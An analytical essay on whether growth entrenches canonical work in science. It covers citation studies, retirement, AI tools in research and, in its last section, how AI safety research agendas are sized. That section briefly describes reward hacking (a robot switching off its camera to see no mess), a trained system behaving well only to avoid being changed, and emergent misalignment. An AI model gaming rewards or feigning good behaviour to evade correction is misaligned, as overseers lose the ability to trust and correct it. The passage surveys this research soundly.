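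The experiment shows that popularity can make a song more popular still, even when listeners are free to ignore what others chose. It is a less reliable guide to how scientists choose what to cite. A scientist who builds on a false result may lose years, while a teenager who downloads a dull song loses very little. Scientists can also repeat an experiment and find that a famous result is wrong, but there is no comparable test for a popular song. The songs also started out equally popular, whereas a new paper competes with works that have been collecting citations for decades. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a paper first becomes famous than about how long it stays famous.

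The number of songs was the same throughout, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of field size. But Salganik and colleagues suspected that having so few songs had weakened the effect of social influence. If they were right, people would rely more on others' choices as the number of options grew, much as Chu and Evans expect overloaded readers to do. Repeating the experiment with 480 or 4,800 songs would be a simple test.

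### The order of new papers

Scientists, too, respond to the order of a list. Many physicists learn of new work from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Each day's papers are announced by email and on the web in the order they arrived. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place in these announcements had a median citation count 83 per cent higher than that of other papers.

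Much of that difference comes from authors who aim for the first position by submitting just after the daily deadline. They may do so with their best papers, or be good at promoting their work in other ways. To separate this from the effect of being seen, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that seemed to have landed in first place by accident. These still had a 44 per cent advantage. Their placement may not have been entirely random, however, because submission times may depend on where people live and how they work.

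Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that in two large communities of theoretical high-energy physicists, papers near the end of the list also got a boost in readers and long-term citations, almost as large as that of papers near the beginning. They ruled out geography as the explanation. A place on the list lasts one day, yet the difference in citations persisted for years, as one would expect from preferential attachment.

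The weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research allows a cleaner comparison, because it lists papers in an effectively random order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First* (2017), found that the paper listed first was about 30 per cent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. They think readers short of time skim the first few titles. That explanation fits the views and downloads better than the citations. In the 2015 working paper, Feenberg and colleagues reported that papers further down the list had fewer views and downloads but not fewer citations, except that the first paper had an advantage and, puzzlingly, the last one also gained. Perhaps economists who need a particular paper find it wherever it is listed, while a few others notice the first and last papers without looking for them.

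These results show that even experts choosing papers in their own subject don't weigh every new paper on its merits. But the lists contain no established work, so one new paper gains at the expense of another. If the order were random, position effects could even help unknown authors. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, the economists who ran the email study suggested randomising the order or designing the software that sorts such lists to account for the effect of position.

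### A prestigious appointment

Merton's Matthew effect concerns the influence of the author's name. It is hard to test because famous scientists may write better papers. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang addressed this problem by studying scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation. The appointment is one of the highest distinctions in biomedical research, and they looked only at articles the scientists had published before receiving it. An article can't improve after publication, so if citations to it rise when its author is appointed, the appointment is a likely cause.

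The comparison group was similar articles by scientists who were not appointed. Citations to the appointed scientists' articles rose after the appointment, but the rise was small and soon faded. It was larger where readers had more reason to doubt an article's quality, and for appointed scientists who had been less prominent before.

This effect is much weaker than the one Merton's laureates described. It may understate the influence of fame in general, because most people who win such appointments are already well known and a further honour adds little. The appointment also brings money, and the new work it funds may have drawn readers to the winners' earlier work, in which case the effect of status alone would be even smaller.

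The result on uncertainty matters most for large fields. If growth leaves readers less time to judge each paper, they will be unsure of the quality of more of the papers they might cite, and a well-known name should count for more. This is an inference from the result, because Azoulay, Stuart and Wang did not compare fields of different sizes.

### The death of a star scientist

Leading scientists may affect a field by more than their reputation. They train students, referee papers and sit on committees, and outsiders may stay away from a subject that somebody else dominates. Max Planck, the physicist, observed that science advances by funerals. In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin took him literally in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*

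One study compared small subfields where an eminent life scientist had died prematurely with those where a similar star went on working. Early deaths are useful here because they have little to do with the state of the research. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, put the number of deaths at nearly 500 and describe the result as a systematic boost to innovation in the subfields of the stars who died.

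After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published roughly 8 per cent more. These newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Of these studies, this one most directly addresses whether established work keeps out new ideas. But it covers the life sciences, where one laboratory head can control a good deal of equipment and money, and the same thing may not happen in mathematics. It also examines the loss of a person rather than their papers, since the star's most famous articles were as easy to cite after the death as before. If newcomers did well anyway, then part of what had kept them out was social, and those social barriers may partly explain why a list of most-cited papers stays stable.

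It is unclear how the effect of a star scientist's death on newcomers depends on the size of the field. One death should matter less in a large field, because no single person can dominate it. But a large field also contains many subfields, each with its own star, and growth might not weaken those stars' influence. Sorting the subfields by yearly output and checking where newcomers gained most would help answer the question.

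### Ageing scientists and mandatory retirement

Most scientists retire before they die, so a field ordinarily loses its older members mainly through retirement. In May 2026 Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* in *Science*. They followed 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, and measured career age from their first publication.

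Researchers reported that the papers scientists cite get older by about a month for every year of their careers. Dagens PS's *Studie* gives figures for medicine, where the average cited paper was 7.9 years old for authors at the start of their careers and 10.1 for those forty years in. That increase of 26 months over forty years is somewhat less than a month a year. The paper a scientist cited most had typically appeared two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. Older scientists were also less likely to write disruptive papers, but Steimer reports that they were better at combining ideas from previously unconnected areas.

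These are still correlations, and the study's comparisons within research teams are more useful. ERR Novaator's *Analüüs* describes more than 190,000 teams in which the corresponding author, usually the senior person, changed from one paper to another. Teams cited newer work when the corresponding author was younger. But a team may change its leader because it is changing its subject, and a new subject often has a newer literature. The researchers also compared preprints with their published versions to see which references appeared during peer review. They concluded that older scientists push younger colleagues towards older work, both as heads of laboratories and as reviewers.

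#### The United States and Britain after 1994

Cui, Lin and their co-authors used a change in American law as a natural experiment. American universities could make professors retire at 70 until 1 January 1994, when the amended Age Discrimination in Employment Act banned the practice, according to the National Academies' *Moving into Retirement* (2014). Some accounts of the study attribute the change to the Supreme Court instead. British academics still had to retire at 65 until 2011, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*, so Britain could serve as the comparison group. The researchers found that references in American papers became older relative to those in British ones, and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement was the cause.

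Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, are not convinced, and their case on this point is strong. The gap was about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. When they extended the series, they found that references had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994, with no visible break afterwards. The two countries had begun to diverge slightly around 1989, five years too early. In Web of Science, papers cited between 1995 and 2024 were on average 10 years old for American authors and 9.9 for British ones.

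The size of the reported gap is also hard to square with the rest of the study. If references age by a month per career year, a gap of 0.3 years would require American authors to have become nearly four career years older, on average, than they would otherwise have been. Suppose that by 1999 professors who had stayed past 70 made up 3 per cent of all authors, which is generous, and that they had been publishing for 45 years while everyone else averaged 15. They would raise the average career age by

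0.03 × (45 − 15) = 0.9 years

and the average age of references by less than a month. The effect might be larger if senior professors influence what their juniors cite, or if they occupy posts that would have gone to younger people. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*, suggests that late retirement reduced hiring by about 20 per cent. But it takes time for missing recruits to change the average, and five years is not long.

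The comparison also measured the age of references, not disruption. Evidence linking retirement to disruption has to come from differences between careers or between countries, and the comparison of countries gives odd results. Cui and his co-authors point out that China and India, with younger scientists, produce more disruptive work than the United States. Using the same data, Larrègue and Gingras found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with 57.5 and 56 per cent of papers scoring above zero, against 26.9 per cent for China, although scientists in all three countries had nearly the same average career age. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet none scored higher than the United States. Either the index measures something other than important new ideas, as its critics have long suspected, or retirement rules have little effect.

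The finding about individual careers is better supported, though it is also uncertain. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* re-tested it with several other citation measures. These also declined with career age, but the measures based on disruption declined most steeply. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) reports on newer work that challenges the idea that scientists become less innovative as they age. But Russell Funk, who helped invent the disruption index, ranks ageing near the top of the explanations for falling disruption, according to Dagens PS.

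#### Why growth makes a field younger

Even if ageing does entrench old papers, it can't easily explain why larger fields would have more stable canons. Fields grow by recruiting, and recruits are mostly young. If everyone joins a field at the start of their career and leaves after 40 years, and the number of recruits grows at a steady rate g, the average career age is

average = 1 ÷ g − 40 ÷ (e^(40g) − 1)

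The table applies this to three cases and assumes that references age by one month per career year.

| Growth of the field | Average career age | References younger than in a constant field by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | |
| Doubles every twelve years | 13 years | 7 months |
| Doubles every three years | 4 years | 16 months |

In their 2022 preprint, Cui and colleagues found that fields with a larger share of older scientists took up new topics more slowly, and that ageing usually came before the slowdown. They said at the time that they could not identify the causal mechanism. If ageing does cause the slowdown, old papers should become less dominant while a field grows fast, and more dominant once growth slows and its large cohorts age. Chu and Evans instead expect old papers to become more dominant while the field is still expanding. Both accounts could be true, since a field may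 be large and old at once, but a study of either should allow for the other.

### Grants that tolerate early failure

If established work draws attention partly because it is safe, funders might change what scientists attempt by penalizing failure less. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso examined this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), again using the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, but this time studying its funding rules. Its investigators had five years of funding, a first review that was lenient about failure, and freedom to change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, were typically shorter, tied to a planned project, and hard to renew without early results.

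The treated group was small, with 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s. The scientists in the comparison group had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso weighted this group to resemble the investigators before their appointment, then compared how the two groups' work changed. The investigators produced about twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 per cent as expected from the comparison. They also had more flops, and the keywords on their papers changed more. Both results are consistent with the investigators taking more risks and not just receiving more attention.

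Still, the institute did not choose its investigators at random. Its committees may have spotted promise that publication records don't show, and they gave the winners more money as well as more time. Prestige is a less likely explanation, because the study of earlier articles found that the same appointment raised citations only a little. But prestige mattered most when a paper's quality was uncertain, as it is for new papers, so it may have had a larger effect on them.

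The result bears on entrenchment only indirectly. It suggests that scientists can be persuaded to explore, at least when they are exceptionally able and well funded, but it doesn't show whether anybody reads what they find. In a very large field, generous grants might produce more unfamiliar ideas without giving readers more time to consider them, and the extra papers would then compete mainly with one another.

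### A natural experiment on the number of papers

The daily lists of new papers offer one way to directly vary the number of papers readers face, because some days bring many more than others. Suppose a physicist always looks at the first paper on the list and at nine others chosen at random.

| Papers on the list | Chance that a paper below the first is looked at | Advantage of the first paper |
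|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 in 19, or 47% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100 | 9 in 99, or 9% | 11 to 1 |

If readers have a fixed amount of attention, papers announced on crowded days should receive fewer citations on average, and the advantage of being listed first should be greater. If readers spend longer on long lists, neither should happen. Researchers would have to account for differences in the papers themselves, since crowded days often follow holidays or conference deadlines, when the papers may be different.

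Researchers could then look at what readers of the crowded lists cite in their next papers. A shift towards famous works after a busy few weeks would be direct evidence for the overload that Chu and Evans describe, in people whose training and age had not changed. But this would test only the effects of a few weeks of crowding, and a field that stays crowded for twenty years may adapt by splitting into specialities or building better filters.

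## Machine learning as a very large field, and the effect of AI tools on research

Machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, is one of the fastest-growing fields in science. Its leading papers changed within about a decade, though they should have been hard to displace if large numbers of new papers protect established work. Machine learning tools now also help scientists in other fields produce papers faster, which may be making those fields larger too.

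### A new canon in a growing field

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, counted the papers on artificial intelligence posted on arXiv up to August 2020. Only 6 per cent dated from 2012 or earlier, and 60 per cent had appeared after 2018. These figures probably exaggerate the field's growth, because computer scientists took up arXiv later than physicists.

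More recent counts show how large the field has become. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,243 submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 437,980 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2015 and 2025, or about 40,000 a year. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) estimates that 23.5 per cent of computer science works that reported a method in 2024 used AI.

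Two papers show how the field's standard references changed. The first, published in 2012 by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, described how they won an image-recognition contest with a deep network, a program built from many layers of simple units called artificial neurons. The second, "Attention Is All You Need", introduced the transformer in 2017, a network design that relates each word in a passage to the others. Both became standard citations within about three years.

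Hao, Xu and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026) that other sciences followed a similar timetable. Before 2015, scientists who used AI often chose older techniques such as support vector machines. Deep networks for images dominated from 2015 to 2022. Since then, large language models, which are transformers trained on huge amounts of text, have become more common.

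Chu and Evans predict that the leading papers in a large field keep their places, but their figures still allow a good deal of change, so machine learning may not be the counterexample it appears to be. For a field of 40,000 papers a year, the figures imply a rank correlation of about 0.64 between one year and the next. If each year's changes were independent of the last, the correlation over ten years would be 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.01, and the order would be almost entirely new. Real rankings probably change less than that, because a paper that drops for one year often recovers.

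### Tools that are easy to test

In a blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), the physicist Steve Hsu found Chu and Evans's theory very plausible but proposed an exception for new tools. He argued that a tool can still spread fast if one researcher or a small laboratory can check that it works, and gave deep learning and CRISPR, a method of editing genes, as examples. He thought new theoretical ideas spread much less easily.

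Overload matters less for such tools because researchers can judge them without reading a paper. A researcher can run a new program on a standard set of images and compare its error rate with the best earlier result. If the new program makes fewer errors, the researcher benefits from adopting it at once, whatever the rest of the field thinks. A new theory may offer no such test, so its supporters have to persuade readers who have little time.

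Hsu gave no data, and the history of deep learning only partly fits his account. Klinger and colleagues note that many of deep learning's key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s. They became practical in the 2010s, once researchers had larger datasets and could use graphics processors that chip makers had developed for video games. AI was a small field for most of the intervening decades, so a large volume of papers can't explain the delay.

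Testing a new method has also become more expensive. A small laboratory could train a leading image-recognition program in 2012, but few laboratories can afford to train a rival to the largest language models. If deep learning spread because it was easy to check, a successor that is expensive to test may spread more slowly.

### Whether the new canon has hardened

Alternatively, the canon may have changed before the field became large. In 2012, arXiv held at most 6 per cent of the AI papers it would hold by August 2020, and most of the papers it held by that later date were posted after the transformer appeared. Researchers who joined later may have built on an existing canon, and may have joined because of its success.

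Klinger and colleagues describe how such a canon could become hard to replace. Once deep learning worked, it attracted investment in data and computing equipment, which gave it an advantage over methods without that support. Researchers also have strong incentives to improve the leading method instead of working on a rival, even if the field would benefit from having both.

There is little direct evidence that attention in machine learning has concentrated on established work. Citations have become more concentrated at most leading AI conferences since about 2021, but the most-cited papers could still be different every year. One could test this by calculating the rank correlation of the field's fifty most-cited papers for each year since 2018, with a correction for rising citation counts.

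### Younger references

Research on reference lists seems to show the opposite of entrenchment. In natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, some researchers worry about "citational amnesia", which *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) defines as a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work that is more than a few years old. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) describes a study by Bollmann and Elliott, who found that papers from 2017 to 2019 cited less old work than papers from 2010 to 2014.

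Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 arXiv papers in 15 fields. In the AI subfields, the average age of references fell from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. Mathematics and physics showed no such trend. Nguyen and Eger concluded that the bias toward recent work is not specific to language researchers, and that references get younger wherever new results arrive quickly.

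Growth alone can make references young. If a literature grows at a steady rate and authors cite earlier papers at random, then

average age of references = 1.44 × doubling time

Klinger and colleagues' figures imply that the AI literature on arXiv doubled about every 2.2 years between the end of 2012 and the end of 2018. At that rate, if researchers cited the literature at random, their references would be just over three years old on average. The actual average was still close to seven years in 2022, so AI researchers cited older work than they would have by choosing at random. Some of their older references were presumably to mathematics and statistics, which have grown more slowly.

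A field that cites mostly recent work can still be entrenched, because its researchers can all cite the same few recent papers. *Forgotten Knowledge*, which covers 71,500 papers on language research, reports that many highly cited papers of the past decade themselves cite work from a narrow span of years. If those highly cited papers remain so, the average age of references should start to rise as they age.

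### A narrower range of topics

Klinger and colleagues also measured the diversity of topics in AI research, using a program that sorted the words in abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured how evenly papers covered the topics, how different the topics were from one another, and a combination of the two. Diversity had stagnated in recent years, even though the number of papers had grown rapidly. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence.

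Bekkerman and colleagues examined the question through 2025 using the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines. They measured how much the words and technical terms in random pairs of papers overlapped. The overlap hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike from 2015, long before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

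Some of the similarity may come from how authors format papers. Papers in health and the life sciences also seemed to converge, but most of that trend disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as licensing terms. They show corrected results only for those two disciplines. Computer science papers have also become more standardised. The share with a section called "Method" or similar rose from 11 to 45 per cent.

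Papers can also become more alike on average without anyone abandoning a topic. Suppose a field has 100 topics with 10 papers each, so that two random papers share a topic 1 per cent of the time. If researchers then publish 9,000 papers on one popular topic, the figure rises to 81 per cent, although every other topic has as many papers as before. This harms the other topics only if they lose researchers, money or readers.

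### Scientists who adopt AI

Hao and colleagues studied how AI affects research in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. They used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent, that used AI. They counted scientists with at least one such paper as adopters.

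Adopters published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists. But prolific scientists are more likely to count as adopters under this definition, even if AI doesn't make them more productive. If every paper had the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7 per cent chance of counting as an adopter, and one with 100 papers would have a 53 per cent chance.

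To reduce this problem, Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had similar records in their first three years, some of whom began using AI in the third year.

| Comparison | Adopters' papers a year | Adopters' citations a year |
|---|---|---|
| All scientists | 3.02 times as many | 4.84 times as many |
| Matched scientists, in the tenth year of their careers | 9.61% more | 24.45% more |

Most of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect which scientists adopt AI. The matched figures may still be too high, because the comparison group includes only scientists who never adopted AI, and those who went on to publish little had fewer chances to adopt it. Hao and colleagues think AI contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

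### How Hao and colleagues measured the narrowing

The study's best-known finding is that AI shrinks the range of scientific topics by 4.63 per cent. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar lists.
2. Draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, and find the average position of each sample.
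3. Measure the distance from that average to the farthest paper in the sample.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the typical distances.

The typical distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. This difference does not show that the range of science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were less than 1 per cent of the total, so that range could narrow noticeably only if AI also drew many scientists away from other subjects.

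Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which could place them closer together even if their subjects were equally varied. Measuring the range of papers that use another popular method, such as electron microscopy, would help check this.

Searching titles and abstracts adds to the difficulty, because it misses many papers that use AI without mentioning it there. Castro-Torres and colleagues used a program to search about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, and found AI methods in 2.1 per cent of the abstracts but 7.6 per cent of the full texts. Papers that use AI as a minor tool may cover a wider range of subjects than those that mention it in the abstract.

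The other well-known result is a 22 per cent fall in "engagement". For all the papers that cite a given work, Hao and colleagues calculated how often those papers cite one another:

engagement = citations among them ÷ number of possible pairs

The measure doesn't cover conversation or collaboration between scientists. It also tends to fall as a work becomes more popular, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than reference lists do. Suppose each citing paper cites two of the others on average. With 21 citing papers, there are 42 citations among 210 pairs, and engagement is 20 per cent. With 41 citing papers, it is 10 per cent. Since AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, a fair comparison should use works with equal citation counts.

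Low engagement among papers that cite the same AI paper may also be a sign of wide use, since a geologist and a cardiologist who use the same program have little reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly broader range of subjects than those citing other papers.

### Other evidence on AI and the range of research

Castro-Torres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about topics using a different method. In most of the 46 fields they studied, the share of papers in the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among the rest. The gap was smaller in computer science. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models at first widened the range of medical research but later narrowed it.

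Hao and colleagues suspect that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plentiful data. They found more AI papers in topics where titles and abstracts often contained words such as "data" and "dataset". But AI papers use those words frequently, which may explain part of the correlation.

AI can also draw attention away from established subjects by making neglected ones easier to study. The AI program AlphaFold predicted structures for many proteins that had no known structure. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

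Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed over a million papers and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Their measure combines novelty with citations, so it partly reflects the popularity of AI. Papers that applied existing AI tools mainly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new phrases.

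*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found no detectable link after 2022 between a subfield's earlier use of AI and the breadth of topics in its papers. This is consistent with the other studies, because each paper could cover as many topics as before even if the field as a whole converged on the same ones.

Programs that propose research themselves may have a stronger narrowing effect. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from such programs with human-written papers in 12 fields. The programs' ideas were closer to existing work in every field and covered a narrower range in all but mathematics.

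### Language models and the number of manuscripts

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi and colleagues measured how language models affect scientists' output. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 to learn which words it favoured, then looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first manuscript that showed the pattern.

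Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI tools went on to post more manuscripts than similar authors who had not. The increase was 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv, a biology archive, and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The researchers left out core AI subjects so that growth in AI research would not inflate the results. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, probably because many of them write in a second language.

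These figures have their own selection problem, because an author whose output rises for some other reason, such as a new grant, posts more manuscripts for the detector to flag. Detection is also unreliable. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four common detectors on 100 abstracts that ChatGPT had polished. The detectors flagged between 3 and 23 of the polished abstracts as AI-written, and between 2 and 18 of the originals. Kusumegi and colleagues used their own detector, but they say it almost certainly misses AI users who edit the text heavily. Those users end up in the comparison group, which would make the estimated increase too small.

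Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist writing in Persuasion, fears that scientists under pressure to publish will use AI tools to produce more incremental papers, causing novel ideas to be overlooked. By Chu and Evans's estimates, the effect on entrenchment would be small, since an increase of 36 to 60 per cent in a field's output would raise the rank correlation of its leading papers by less than 0.02. Newer tools may increase output far more, however.

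Language models also change what scientists read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared arXiv visits from Bing with visits from Google before and after the change. Bing users began to open more books, slightly newer papers and papers with fewer citations. Scientists who adopted language models also began to cite works that were 0.38 years younger on average and had about 2 per cent fewer citations.

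Kusumegi and colleagues take this as evidence that language models lead researchers away from established work. But newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so the 2 per cent difference may come entirely from the age of the cited papers. Comparing cited papers of the same age would show whether adopters rely less on famous ones.

Reviewers may come to rely more on established names even if authors do not. Among manuscripts without signs of AI use, those written in more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference. Among AI-assisted manuscripts, those in more complex prose were less likely to be published. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge quality by the writing may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions.

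## Whether growth could fix AI safety research on its early agendas

AI safety research is a small part of the work on artificial intelligence, but its presence at machine learning conferences has grown much faster than the conferences themselves. A few people chose many of its central problems when the field was tiny. If growth entrenches established work, thousands of newcomers could spend their careers on those problems even if other problems should now come first.

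### Three early agendas

A research agenda is a set of problems and methods that a group proposes to pursue together. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, set out five problems, which it illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
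- *Scalable oversight*: people can check only a little of the robot's work, but it must do all of it well.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot experiments with mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: the robot learned to clean offices and now has to clean a factory.

In the mid-2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a more theoretical agenda known as agent foundations. Its questions included how a machine should reason about its own reasoning and how to design one that lets people correct it. "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019) added the worry that training could produce a system with a goal of its own. Such a system might behave well during training solely to avoid being changed.

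Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit "Concrete Problems" with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom into a technical programme. Because "Concrete Problems" mostly lists problems, researchers can keep citing it even as they replace every method in it. Agent foundations depends more on a particular way of working, so it could disappear if researchers abandoned that approach.

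### How large the field is

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs to the field. Estimates of its size therefore vary widely.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or some 2 per cent of all AI research. The count relies on a broad definition of AI safety and a program that sorts articles automatically. Yearly output grew by 312 per cent over the period, doubling about every two and a half years. If growth was steady, the field went from roughly 3,300 articles in 2018 to 13,600 in 2023.

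*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a much narrower count. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The count covers work on advanced AI and misalignment and excludes papers on fairness or ordinary reliability.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
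|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers doubled about every eleven months. That rate overstates how fast the whole field grew, because many safety researchers used to publish elsewhere and many still do.

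Staff numbers have grown more slowly. In 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical research at organisations known for AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical questions. These figures leave out many university researchers who work on safety outside these organisations.

ETO's definition therefore gives well over a hundred times as many papers for 2023 as the conference count. Depending on the count used, AI safety is either already a fairly large field by Chu and Evans's standards or still a very small one.

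### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

No published study seems to have measured how quickly AI safety's most-cited works change. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists an analysis of citation networks as future work. The closest evidence is about who writes papers together and which topics they choose.

Roytburg and Miller compared AI safety with AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as biased decisions. They started from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its keywords, then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same community.

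The study gives separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. All three percentages fit together exactly if, for each link between the communities, there are 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

2.77 ÷ (2.77 + 1) = 73.5%

2.14 ÷ (2.14 + 1) = 68.2%

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The calculation therefore seems to leave out the 51 per cent of authors in the network whose papers contained keywords from both communities. Among the remaining authors, random pairing would put about half of all links within a community, so the divide is real, but it is among the more specialised half of the researchers.

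Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore arises because the whole network depends on a few well-connected people, not because of the gap between safety and ethics.

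Co-authorship does not show what people read or cite. Two groups that rarely write together may still use the same famous papers, or each may have its own canon.

### Topics in the peer-reviewed literature

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, that they found by November 2023. The terms in the abstracts formed four clusters: the safety of people and society, safe reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), supervised learning, and attacks on AI systems. They also sorted the papers by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine would accept correction, a central topic in MIRI's agenda.

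On this evidence, MIRI's agenda never dominated the peer-reviewed literature. But the search accepted any AI paper with a word beginning "robust", so it included work on noisy data by people who may not consider themselves safety researchers. It also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the theoretical work appears.

The conference data also show little work on MIRI's agenda, with only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers on agent foundations. But they show more concentration elsewhere, with four topics accounting for 73 per cent of the papers: interpretability (working out what a trained network computes), alignment training, adversarial robustness, and red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave). Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

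### Agendas from year to year

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in a series of annual surveys that cover forum posts as well as papers. It groups about 800 links under some 70 agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but the compilers say they also looked harder this time. According to the survey's *Methodology* page, the field grows by around 20 per cent a year.

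The table counts the outputs that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists for groups of agendas. The total is 772, excluding the lists for individual companies, though some works may be counted more than once.

| Group of agendas | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 65 | 8% |
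| Everything else | 322 | 42% |

Several agendas from the 2024 survey no longer have entries of their own. One is "cyborgism", which proposed using language models to extend human thinking. New entries include emergent misalignment, which already had 17 outputs. It is the discovery that training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as giving harmful advice, can make it behave badly in general. Other agendas from the 2024 survey have lasted, including the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

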